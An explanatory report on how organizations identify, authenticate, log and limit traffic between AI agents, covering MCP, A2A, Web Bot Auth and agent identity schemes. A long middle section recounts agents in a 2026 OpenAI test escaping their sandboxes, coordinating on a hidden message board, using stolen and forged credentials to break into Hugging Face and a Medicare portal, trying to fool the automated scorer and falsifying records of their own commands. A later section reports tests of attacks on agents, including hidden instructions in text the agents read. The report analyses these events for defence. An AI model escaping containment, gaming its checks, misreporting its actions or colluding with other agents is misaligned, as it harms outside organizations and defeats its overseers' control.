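# Monitoring and controlling traffic between AI agents run by different organizations

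## What passes between AI agents, and who can observe it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task through tools or other services. Businesses and private users run agents to write code, answer customers, compare products and book travel. For some of this work, an agent has to go outside the systems of the company that runs it to open another company's website, query another company's database, or hand part of the job to another company's agent. Monitoring this traffic means recording and examining the exchanges, and controlling it means deciding which ones to allow and how many. A company can do both inside its own systems, but when a task involves several companies, each holds only its own part of the record.

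Unlike older automated software, an AI agent works out its requests as it runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Because no programmer wrote out the sequence of requests beforehand, an outside company has no fixed script to compare the traffic with.

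The operator is the organization or person that runs an agent and controls its software and keys. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for. The receiving organization is the one whose agent or service gets a request from an outside agent and must decide whether to honor it.

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant agent to book a flight from Sydney to Tokyo for less than $900, leaving after nine in the morning. The traveller is the principal, and a software company operates the assistant. The assistant sends a request to a booking agency's agent, which then sends one to an airline's agent. The agency is the receiving organization for the first request and the operator making the second, and the airline has to decide how to respond. The airline receives a message from the agency's software, prompted by the assistant, on behalf of a person the airline may never have dealt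 with.

Chains this long are still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 organizations rarely connected agents on purpose, even across their own departments. Customer-facing agents mostly had narrow, tightly controlled jobs. But the parts needed for longer chains already exist.

### Two protocols, and agents that use websites

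Much of the traffic between agents and outside services uses two protocols, or agreed message formats. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to work with tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to hand work to other agents.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Until then, developers had to write a separate connection for every data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The protocol has three roles. The host is the application the user deals with, such as a desktop assistant. It creates a client for each connection, and each client exchanges messages with exactly one server, a program that offers tools such as a flight search. Some servers run on the user's own computer, and others run at a different company. Only traffic with servers at a different company crosses an organizational boundary.

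A tool call is a short structured text that names the operation and the tool and gives the tool's input. Since the Model Context Protocol's revision of July 28, 2026, every call is self-contained. Calls sent over the web must also repeat the operation and the tool's name in their headers, which precede the message body, so a gateway or rate limiter can sort calls without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should get only the context it needs. This protects the user's privacy but leaves the server's operator with little idea of why a request was made.

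*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55 percent let any client use their tools without credentials. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

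Google released A2A in April 2025. Under A2A, the agency in the flight example publishes an Agent Card, a structured text file at a fixed address on its website that lists the agent's name, skills, network address and accepted ways of authenticating. The assistant downloads the card and feeds the card's free-text descriptions to its model, which selects an agent partly based on them. The assistant then sends a message to the agency's agent, which opens a numbered task, reports states such as "working" or "input required", and then returns the result, here an itinerary.

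Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the protocol is designed to treat the other agent as opaque. The caller cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The software company behind the assistant therefore cannot learn from the protocol that the agency went on to contact an airline.

Public use of A2A is small. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 Agent Cards. Ghumare counts more than 150 organizations that support the protocol. The two figures are compatible because a public scan would miss companies that exchange cards through private registries or enter a partner's address by hand. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also note that authentication and card signatures are both optional.

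Many agents use neither protocol and operate a website through a browser, reading pages and filling in forms as a person would. The site's owner receives what look like ordinary page requests, though their headers can still differ from those of a real browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that in 89 percent of its requests, one agent tool, Browser Use, sent header values that break the rules real browsers follow. A developer could correct this error, so it is an unreliable way to tell agents from people.

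### How much agent traffic is there?

No published measurement isolates traffic between different organizations' agents. The widely quoted figures cover automation of every kind, and they differ in what they count. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, cites two: the security company Imperva put automated clients above 53 percent of its customers' web traffic in 2025, and Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, put them at 57.5 percent of requests for web pages in June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports a much lower automated share, 35.49 percent, because it uses Cloudflare's data for all web requests, including images and other page components.

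The security company HUMAN Security attributed about 2 percent of the traffic it observed to agents, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026). The company also reports that traffic from agents and agent-driven browsers rose 7,851 percent during 2025.

HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), which covers August 2026, gives the best recent picture of what browser agents do. Agent traffic grew 27 percent that month, and the company's customers blocked 21.9 percent of it. Travel sites received 16.3 percent. Product and search pages made up 80 percent of activity, and checkout and payment only 2.1 percent, so few agents were buying. The company sells tools for managing agents, and its count leaves out agents it mistook for people. The figures are best read as a trend among its own customers.

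### Hashes, signatures, tokens and encryption

Most proposals for checking agents combine a few cryptographic tools. One is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second document that matches. If the airline stores the hash of an itinerary, it can later show whether a disputed copy matches the original. A hash is weaker at keeping secrets, because someone who suspects that it stands for a passport number can hash every possible number and compare.

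A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer publishes. The signer's software computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The signed content may still be false. For example, an agency can validly sign a card that falsely promises the lowest fares in Asia. A thief who has the agency's private key can also produce valid signatures.

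An access token is a string of characters that an agent presents with its requests. It grants specific permissions until it expires, and in its simplest form it works for whoever holds it. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing one. The traveller signs in on the airline's own page and approves a list of permissions. The airline's system then gives the assistant a token, so the assistant never receives the traveller's password.

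Transport encryption, the system behind web addresses that begin with "https", scrambles data between the two ends of a connection and reveals any tampering on the way. According to TechnologyChecker, 95.10 percent of web requests used it in the third quarter of 2026. It protects data only within a single connection, and the flight booking involves at least two, one from the assistant to the agency and another from the agency to the airline. The agency's computers decrypt what arrives on the first and write a new message for the second. Encryption therefore protects both connections from outsiders but does not stop the agency from reading or rewording what it passes along.

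### Who can see the flight booking

The table follows the booking from each position. It assumes that every connection uses transport encryption and that nobody has agreed to share records.

| Observer | What it can see | What encryption hides from it | What it misses for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's operator | The traveller's instructions, the assistant's steps, messages to and from the agency | Messages between agency and airline | The agency's tools, plans and internal records |
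| Booking agency | The assistant's request, its own agent's steps, messages to and from the airline | The traveller's conversation with the assistant | Whether the request matches what the traveller wanted |
| Airline | The agency's request, its own seat and fare data, the final booking | Messages between assistant and agency | Who started the chain, unless the agency passes that on |
| Network carrier | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Message bodies, headers and tokens | Everything that happens inside the companies |
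| Delivery network that decrypts for the agency | Requests and replies on the connections it handles | Connections that bypass it | The agency's internal processing |
| Regulator | Records that companies publish or hand over | The content of any traffic it obtains from a carrier | Records that nobody kept, or that sit beyond its legal reach |

Of the two kinds of network company in the table, a carrier moves encrypted data it cannot read, while a content delivery network such as Cloudflare often stands in for the website. The encrypted connection then ends on the content delivery network's machines, so it can read the headers and body before passing them on. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, write for Cloudflare that more than 20 percent of the web sits behind its network and that nearly 80 percent of leading AI companies are customers. No other observer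 in the table is as likely to see more than one link of the same chain. The site owner sees this traffic in less detail. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) relied on Cloudflare's reports for one site, which counted requests by page, declared software name, verification status, network and outcome. Cloudflare kept these reports for about a week.

A cloud company that rents the agency its computers is even closer to the messages, since they sit decrypted in the memory of machines it owns. Contracts, and sometimes special hardware, keep it from reading them.

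Even perfect records of the messages would not fully explain what the user is told, because the model in the middle rewrites what it receives. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes this problem in AI search, where the user gets an answer instead of the page, so neither the user nor the publisher can see what changed in between. If the assistant tells the traveller that no flight leaves after nine, the traveller cannot tell whether the airline had no later flights, the agency left them out, or the assistant's model made an error.

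### Four separate jobs

A receiving organization that wants to manage outside agents has four jobs, and doing one well does not accomplish the others. Authentication means checking who or what sent a request. Authorization means deciding whether the sender may do what it asks. Logging means recording what happened, and limiting means capping how much any sender may do in a given time.

Chowdhury's proposal for websites shows all four in a single request. The agent's software attaches its operator's signature, a declared purpose and, where needed, a token showing that a particular user has delegated access. The site refuses the request with the web's standard code for an identity failure if the signature fails, and with a different code if the signature is valid but the site's terms forbid that purpose. When the site serves the page, it signs a receipt and adds it to a log whose entries are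 linked by hashes, so that a later change to one entry breaks the links after it. The site can also cap requests for each operator. The prototype adds less than a millisecond per request. Chowdhury acknowledges that a signed purpose can be false and that a site cannot force a scraper to sign anything.

The airline could therefore sell a ticket the traveller didn't want, even after confirming that the request came from the agency, that the agency may buy seats and that it stayed within its cap. The airline might never learn that the traveller had set a limit of $900. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

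### Three settings

How well a company can do these jobs depends on what it shares with the organization running the other agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum common governance that binds the agents.

In the first, which they call singular governance, one organization governs every agent. Suppose a single travel group ran the assistant, the agency and the airline. It could set every agent's permissions, collect all the logs in one place and switch off any agent that misbehaved. One agent's error could still spread to the others, but the group could trace and correct the failures without asking anyone.

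Under federated governance, several organizations accept a common set of rules but still run their own agents. They might, for instance, join a booking marketplace that checks its members' identities. The airline can demand whatever the rules entitle it to, and the marketplace can expel a member, but the airline cannot rewrite the agency's instructions to its agent or test that agent at will. The members' interests also differ. An agency that earns commission has a reason to steer travellers toward more expensive seats, and its agent may do so without breaking any of the common rules.

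Open environments have no central authority. When the assistant finds an unfamiliar agency on the internet, the two have no contract or shared administrator. Reid and colleagues recommend starting from distrust and verifying and containing every interaction. Voluntary standards can help, but only with parties that adopt them. A hostile or malfunctioning agent can come from anywhere. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

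A company's control weakens from one setting to the next because governing an agent requires access that the company progressively loses. Tracing a fault requires other companies' logs, and testing a system before use requires running everyone's agents together. The usual deterrents also weaken, because an operator can discard an agent's identity and create another, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter software. Reid and colleagues add that a company enters a harder setting by choosing where to deploy its agent, regardless of the agent's technical ability. Because they classify a setting by the least governance its participants have in common, a single unknown agency puts the whole booking in the open setting, even if that agency and the airline have worked under contract for years.

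## What did the 2026 break-ins show about identifying another company's agents?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI models taking a test of how well they could attack software, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that were supposed to have no direct internet access, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in an internal server to reach the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. They used those credentials and some flaws in Hugging Face's own software to break in. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers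 and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses an AI model to sort through its security records, and a combination of signals revealed the intruders. By then they had spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. The company cut off their access on Monday, July 13.

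When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it had recognized that the intruder was an autonomous agent system. It described many thousands of small actions spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It did not know whose system this was or which model powered it, and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Most of the agents in fact ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

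Hugging Face learned the details of the July 2026 attack largely from logs that the intruding agents had left on a code sandbox. The company used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 for its later technical timeline, which is quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A victim with only its own server logs might have learned much less.

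Hugging Face also had an identification problem when it investigated the attack. It first asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a downloadable model on its own machines.

### How the two companies made the connection

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
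|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to agents using an internal server as a message board; staff let the test continue | |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of that server, and rebuild it | |
| July 8–10 | Agents reach the internet again and find 14 working Hugging Face credentials | Earliest intruder actions that the company later recovered (July 9) |
| July 11–13 | Agents carry out the attack | The company detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
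| July 16–17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | The company announces the breach, source unknown |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact Hugging Face | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them |

That last exchange showed whose agents they were. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same account from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference: OpenAI asked for help canceling the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them, and realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account where the agents kept their files. OpenAI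 named its models publicly the next day.

Hugging Face's evidence included a server name that pointed to OpenAI. A server name alone is weak proof, because an attacker can plant one or route traffic through someone else's machine. This one became convincing only when compared with OpenAI's records.

### What only OpenAI's records could show

Hugging Face could not have counted the agents, read their instructions or learned what they were trying to do. The best evidence on these points is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and from about 1,300 transcripts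 of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Roughly 1,200 ended up on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public.

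METR also found from the transcripts that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get it to accept their cheating. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) had said they were trying to get the test's solutions.

These findings have limits. OpenAI set the investigation's dates and agreed with METR on the seven questions it would address. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators had far too much text to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

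The transcripts also had problems. They did not give times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of a command or its result, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test. Still, a sample check suggested that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, so there is little doubt about the group's rough size.

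### What outsiders found in September

Some of the evidence was on the public web. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, began when three people at Parse, a startup, learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found pieces of code that agents had stored on a public web service. One piece referred to an OpenAI server and another to Hugging Face's internal network. Over two weeks, the group decoded more than 80,000 such programs.

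Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own investigation. It had known that the agents used services of this kind, but it hadn't known about this collection, which had stayed online for more than two months. It said the programs were duplicates of ones it already had, so the public learned much more from the reconstruction than Hugging Face did.

A stored program also shows only what an agent tried to run, and the program may have failed or never run. The published data is preliminary. The group removed credentials, personal details and descriptions of Hugging Face's systems, and withheld whatever it had not decoded. Outsiders can therefore check that the attack was broad, but cannot trace every step from this data. The group also had a large advantage because it already knew that an attack had happened and who was behind it.

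### Did it start in May?

Related activity started in May or slightly earlier, but the attack itself did not. According to OpenAI's event list, an agent wrote a file to the internal server on April 20, and the first message to other agents was sent on May 12. On May 13, an agent used a Hugging Face credential that someone had exposed online. On May 26, agents reached outside sites through the server, and others used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around that time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

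OpenAI reports no evidence connecting the May 26 activity on Hugging Face, which took place in a different research project, to the July break-in. The individual events were probably unconnected, but OpenAI also reports that the research agents involved in July had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. It found that information sharing between agents that were not supposed to communicate had become more serious over one of the model's training runs. The habit of sharing information this way may have carried over to July even if no particular file or credential did.

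### The Medicare portal

A second break-in took place in the early morning of June 19, Australian time, according to documents tabled in Australia's parliament and laid out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that there was no evidence the agent had reached personal information.

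Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI had an internal record of the breach by August 12. On September 10, it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's security staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

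The agency learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI had known for at least the last 29 of those days. In the earlier weeks, OpenAI had the evidence in its files, but nobody had looked at it.

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days but could not identify it. Services Australia learned of its break-in almost three months late, and learned the intruder's identity at the same time. Both identifications depended on OpenAI searching its own records.

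### Agents that declare themselves and agents that do not

Most identity proposals are written for agents that declare themselves. An operator publishes a card or signs requests so that other companies will recognize its agent and let it in. The agents in these two cases declared nothing, but that isn't enough to conclude that undeclared agents belong to criminals or to companies with something to hide.

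OpenAI doesn't fit that description. It is one of the best-known AI companies, and it named itself within about a day of making the connection to Hugging Face. Its agents were anonymous because OpenAI did not know they were on Hugging Face. No one at the company had meant them to go there, so no one had given them an identity to use.

The agents weren't especially secretive toward people, either. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the METR investigation under the same title. They gave themselves names on the message board, where being recognizable helped them work together, but they would have gained nothing by introducing themselves to Hugging Face.

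A receiving organization therefore cannot infer much about an operator from the fact that its agent is undeclared. It also cannot assume that a reputable operator whose declared agents behave well has no undeclared ones.

### Would the usual measures have changed the outcome?

Signed requests would not have revealed the source, because an agent can leave the signature off. The agents approached Hugging Face with working credentials for real accounts, so an ordinary identity check would have passed them. Requiring each credential to be used with a private key held on its owner's computer could have slowed them down, because a copy found online would have been useless by itself. It would not have stopped them, though, because they later obtained signing keys at both companies and forged credentials that the systems accepted.

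Signing would hardly have helped the Medicare portal. OpenAI said in its email that its agent had needed no account or password. A public statistics site could not require signatures from every visitor without turning away ordinary people using browsers.

Automatically comparing credentials and server names in shared logs might have identified OpenAI on July 13 instead of July 20, since each company had half of the information needed for a match. But the attack was over by July 13. To stop it, OpenAI would have had to share live records of traffic that it believed its sandboxes could not send. Other companies would have had to take part too, because OpenAI counted four accounts on four further services that the agents had used during the incident. In the Medicare case, the record already existed, but nobody read it for almost two months.

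A request cap at Hugging Face would have done little. The 17,600 recovered actions average fewer than three a minute over four and a half days. Some came in bursts, and many did not involve a request to Hugging Face's public site, but the total is small for a platform used by software developers. The agents could also have divided their requests among the 14 accounts. One agent carried out the Medicare breach in about an hour.

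The volume was much higher elsewhere. Agents created almost a million links on the public service that Swarm traces examined. A strict cap would have hindered them, but the service's owner had no particular reason to watch for an attack on somebody else. Agents were so active on OpenAI's internal server that they knocked it offline on July 4, and staff discovered the administrator-level break-in while restoring it. Limits on that server could have hampered the message board before any traffic left the company.

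A duty to notify would have helped Services Australia most. With a deadline of a few days from discovery, it would have heard about the breach in mid-August, and a named contact would have saved it several more days in September. Neither measure would have prevented the breach. A duty that began once OpenAI was sure would have changed nothing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

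A duty to report earlier might have mattered more. If OpenAI had been required to investigate and report the forbidden internet access of May 26, Hugging Face could have learned more than six weeks before the attack that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' exposed credentials. It could then have searched for other exposed credentials and canceled them. This assumes that OpenAI's staff would have understood what they found. In June they did not, when they traced an alert to the message board and advised that the test could go on.

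Only OpenAI could have used the measure most likely to have stopped the July attack, which was monitoring its agents' reasoning and actions during tests. The company now has AI models do this and alert staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it made that estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and the page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

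## How can a service tell whose agent is calling?

In both 2026 break-ins, the victims learned whose agent had entered their systems only after OpenAI searched its own records. An operator that wants other companies to recognize its agent can attach an identifier to every request. The receiving organization then has to check that the identifier is genuine and decide how far to rely on it.

### What should an identifier name?

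When the assistant in the flight example contacts the booking agency, the question "whose agent is this?" has several correct answers. The answer could be the AI model that plans the assistant's steps, the software product built around the model, the running copy that sent the request, the company that operates the assistant, or the traveller it serves.

| The identifier names | What the agency could do with it | Main weakness |
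|---|---|---|
| The model | Add checks for a model with a known flaw | Many unrelated operators use the same model |
| The software and its version | Refuse a faulty version | Honest and dishonest people can run the same software |
| The running instance | Trace or stop one malfunctioning session | It may exist for only minutes, so it builds up no track record |
| The operator | Set a cap, complain or sue | It covers all of the operator's users alike |
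| The principal | Send a bill or open the right account | It exposes the person to everyone who receives it |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. The ID would link to information about the system, including any safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The paper compares this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one aircraft and also leads to facts about every aircraft of the same type. An instance ID would help an investigator find one session among millions, but an outsider could learn little from it without the cooperation of the operator, who holds the session's records.

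Many services today get only a client ID, a string they issue to software when it registers. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for signing in online, South argues that this is too little information and describes four models that could do better. In the first, a company treats an agent like its other software and adds the model, maker and version to the agent's credentials. In the second, the agent's identity is derived from the user's signed-in session, so a service sees both the user and the agent. In the third, organizations keep their own identity systems and agree to accept one another's credentials. In the fourth, each instance of an agent holds its own keys and can present a globally unique identifier to anyone. A company could combine these models, for example by putting the model and version in a credential that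 its partners have agreed to accept.

Such credentials are hard for an outside organization to check. Some companies identify their internal software by inspecting the machines it runs on, which an outside company cannot do. For a time, MCP relied on a method that lets any program register itself with a server, and South warns that this creates many clients with no link to a real organization. The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) adds that current methods work well only because most agents are still simple and stay within one organization's systems.

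Know Your Agent (KYA) schemes are named after banks' know-your-customer checks. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, uses the name for two kinds of protection. The service checks any evidence of who operates the agent and what its user allowed. It also applies safeguards to consequential actions, including a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the user, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These safeguards work even when an agent carries no identifier.

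Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the best identifier depends on its purpose, and that sometimes a service need not identify the agent. For example, a site that wants to send agents a simpler page only has to know that the visitor is software, while one seeking compensation for a fraudulent booking needs to find a liable person or company.

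When a request comes from an unknown agent, the operator is usually the most useful party to identify. The operator is still there after the session ends, can repair or switch off the agent, and can be taken to court. The service would also have to take the operator's word for most of the other identifiers, because outsiders can't see which model or version is running.

### How a website checks a signed request

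Websites have long tried to recognize automated visitors by the software name in the request headers or by network address. Neither is reliable, because anyone can copy a software name, and many network addresses belong to cloud companies that rent them to one customer after another. A password for each site would be safer, but an agent that visits thousands of sites can't arrange one with each.

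In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose digital signatures instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, is a draft dated September 1, 2026, from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Developers have already written programs that send and check these signatures.

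In the flight example, the assistant's operator first creates a pair of keys. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own website. The private key stays with the software that sends the assistant's requests.

For each request, that software signs selected parts of the message. It must sign either the name of the agency's site or the full address of the page it is requesting. It must also sign the address of the operator's directory, the signature's start and expiry times, and a key ID, which is a hash of the public key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Three extra headers carry the signature, the list of what it covers and the directory's address.

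The agency's server reads the directory's address from the request. If it has no recent copy of the directory, it downloads one over an encrypted connection and saves it for later requests, so downloads are rare. The server then finds the key with the matching ID and checks that the signature is valid and has not expired.

The agency can classify a request as verified, invalid or unverified. A request is unverified if the agency couldn't decide whether it was valid, for example because the operator's directory was offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep this result separate from "invalid", since the agency can't learn anything about the sender from an outage.

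The agency has to store each key together with the address that published it. If it stored only the keys, an attacker could send a request that names the attacker's own directory, and the agency would store the attacker's key. The attacker could then sign a second request with that key but name the assistant's operator as the source. The agency would find the key in its memory, accept the signature and attribute the request to the operator. The operator would have no way to notice, because nobody would have contacted its directory.

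The download is also risky because the sender chooses the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the agency's network, hoping the agency's server will contact it. The draft advises servers to refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each download.

### Copied requests

A replay is the reuse of a copied request or signature. The IETF draft limits how long a copied signature works, but leaves the receiving organization to detect and reject replays. If a signature covers only the name of the agency's site, it works for any page, action or content on that site until it expires. Someone who copies the assistant's signed request for a list of flights could use the same signature to submit a booking.

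A content delivery network that decrypts traffic for the agency could copy the request, and so could a thief who gets into server logs where the agency has stored the headers.

The agency can close most of this gap with stricter requirements. It can refuse the request and ask for a new signature that also covers the page and the type of action. To protect the details of a booking, the signature must also cover a hash of the message body. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only read pages and have no body. The agency can also require a nonce, a value the sender uses only once, and reject any value it has seen before. This works only if all of the agency's servers share one up-to-date list of used values. Otherwise an attacker could send copies of a request to two servers at once, and both would accept them.

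The protocol also identifies only the immediate sender in a chain of requests. The assistant's signature covers the agency's site name, so it would not be valid on the agency's new message to the airline.

A company that forwards a request without rewriting it can add its own signature next to the original one. In an example from the draft, an agent uses another company's remote browser, and the browser signs the agent's signature along with the request. The website can then confirm that the browser passed on a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it. Proving that authorization requires a separate mechanism.

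### Signed agent cards identify the other side

Web Bot Auth helps the agency recognize the assistant, and a signed Agent Card helps the assistant recognize the agency. Under the A2A specification, the agency's software converts the card's text into a standard form, signs it, and attaches the signature and the key's ID. The assistant's software converts the card the same way and checks the signature with the agency's public key.

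If the assistant downloads the card directly from the agency's website, the encrypted connection already confirms which site supplied it. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a registry or a partner's catalog, where someone could have changed the card's network address or list of skills.

The signature helps only if the assistant knows which key belongs to the agency. A fraudster can copy the agency's description into a new card and sign it with a different key, and that signature will also be valid. A signature also doesn't make the card's free text safe for the assistant's model to read. A2A makes card signatures optional, so an assistant that required them would have to ignore some legitimate agencies.

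### A request between two organizations that know each other

Web Bot Auth is for organizations with no prior agreement. Organizations that have agreed to work together can check more, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a design for them. Each organization runs its own certificate authority, a service that issues signed statements tying a key to a name, and there is no central authority above them. Each agent's certificate gives the agent's organization and role, an expiry date, and an identifier, which is a hash of the agent's public key. The organizations exchange their authorities' public keys before the first request.

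One of the paper's test cases involves two universities, Org 1 and Org 2. An agent at Org 1 asks Org 2 to mark a student, Sam Rivera, as graduated in Org 2's records. Under the design, the request goes through these steps:

1. Org 1's agent signs the request and attaches its certificate.
2. Org 2's software confirms that the signature matches the agent's identifier.
3. It checks that Org 1's authority issued the certificate, that the certificate names an agent of Org 1 and has not expired, and that Org 2 has not revoked its trust in Org 1.
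4. It confirms that Org 2's own agent, which will answer, is running the approved model, tools and instructions.
5. Org 2's agent starts work. Outside organizations may read Org 2's records but not change them, so the software blocks the agent when it tries to save the change.

In a demonstration run without these checks, Org 2's agent saved the change. With the checks on, the request passed every identity test, so Org 2 knew who was asking, but the rule against outside changes was still needed to stop it.

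Nguyen and Husain tested the design against 14 attacks. They ran each attack three times for every combination of five wordings and five AI models, and used a panel of five judge models to decide whether it had failed. Without the checks, 43 percent of attacks failed because the models sometimes refused to cooperate. With all the checks, 84 percent failed. Ordinary tasks succeeded 92 percent of the time with the checks and 91 percent without them. The checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request.

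| Attack | Failed without checks | Failed with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials asks for a student's record | 20% | 100% |
| Agent presents an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone edits the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Partner organization orders a change to records | 15% | 71% |
| Text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
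| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The 84 percent is an average over the attacks Nguyen and Husain chose. Eight of the attacks triggered a check written for that case and always failed in the full system. The other six failed 63 percent of the time on average. The same software would have scored lower on a list with more hidden instructions and fewer bad certificates.

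The crossing between organizations was also the least tested part of the experiment. All eight simulated organizations ran inside one program, which checked a request's signature and certificate where it first entered the group. When the request crossed to another organization, the program checked only whether that partner's access had been revoked. The models were small and old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so their refusal rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would refuse. In some runs without the full checks, the judges may have scored empty replies. These problems can't explain gains from near zero to 100 percent, but Nguyen and Husain treat changes of 10 to 25 points as noise.

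They have also released a software package that goes further than the simulation by letting the receiving organization check the caller's model, tools and instructions against a list that the caller's own authority has approved. The evidence comes from the computer that runs the calling agent, so an attacker who controls that computer can falsify it. The published results don't cover this package.

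### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid Web Bot Auth signature proves only that someone signed certain parts of a message with the private key matching a public key published at a certain web address. The service has to infer anything else it wants to know about the caller.

Anyone, including a fraudster, can register a web address and sign requests correctly. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognize them. A signature is therefore most useful when the agency has dealt with the same address before. After a year of bookings without complaints, the agency has some reason to trust the next request, and the signature shows that the request comes from the same source. The agency has no such history with a new address, even one with an impressive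 name.

The July break-in showed that key theft is a realistic concern, and Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but each website keeps accepting the key until the website's saved copy of the directory expires. In the draft's sample directory, that takes up to a day. The operator can set a shorter period, but websites then have to download the directory more often.

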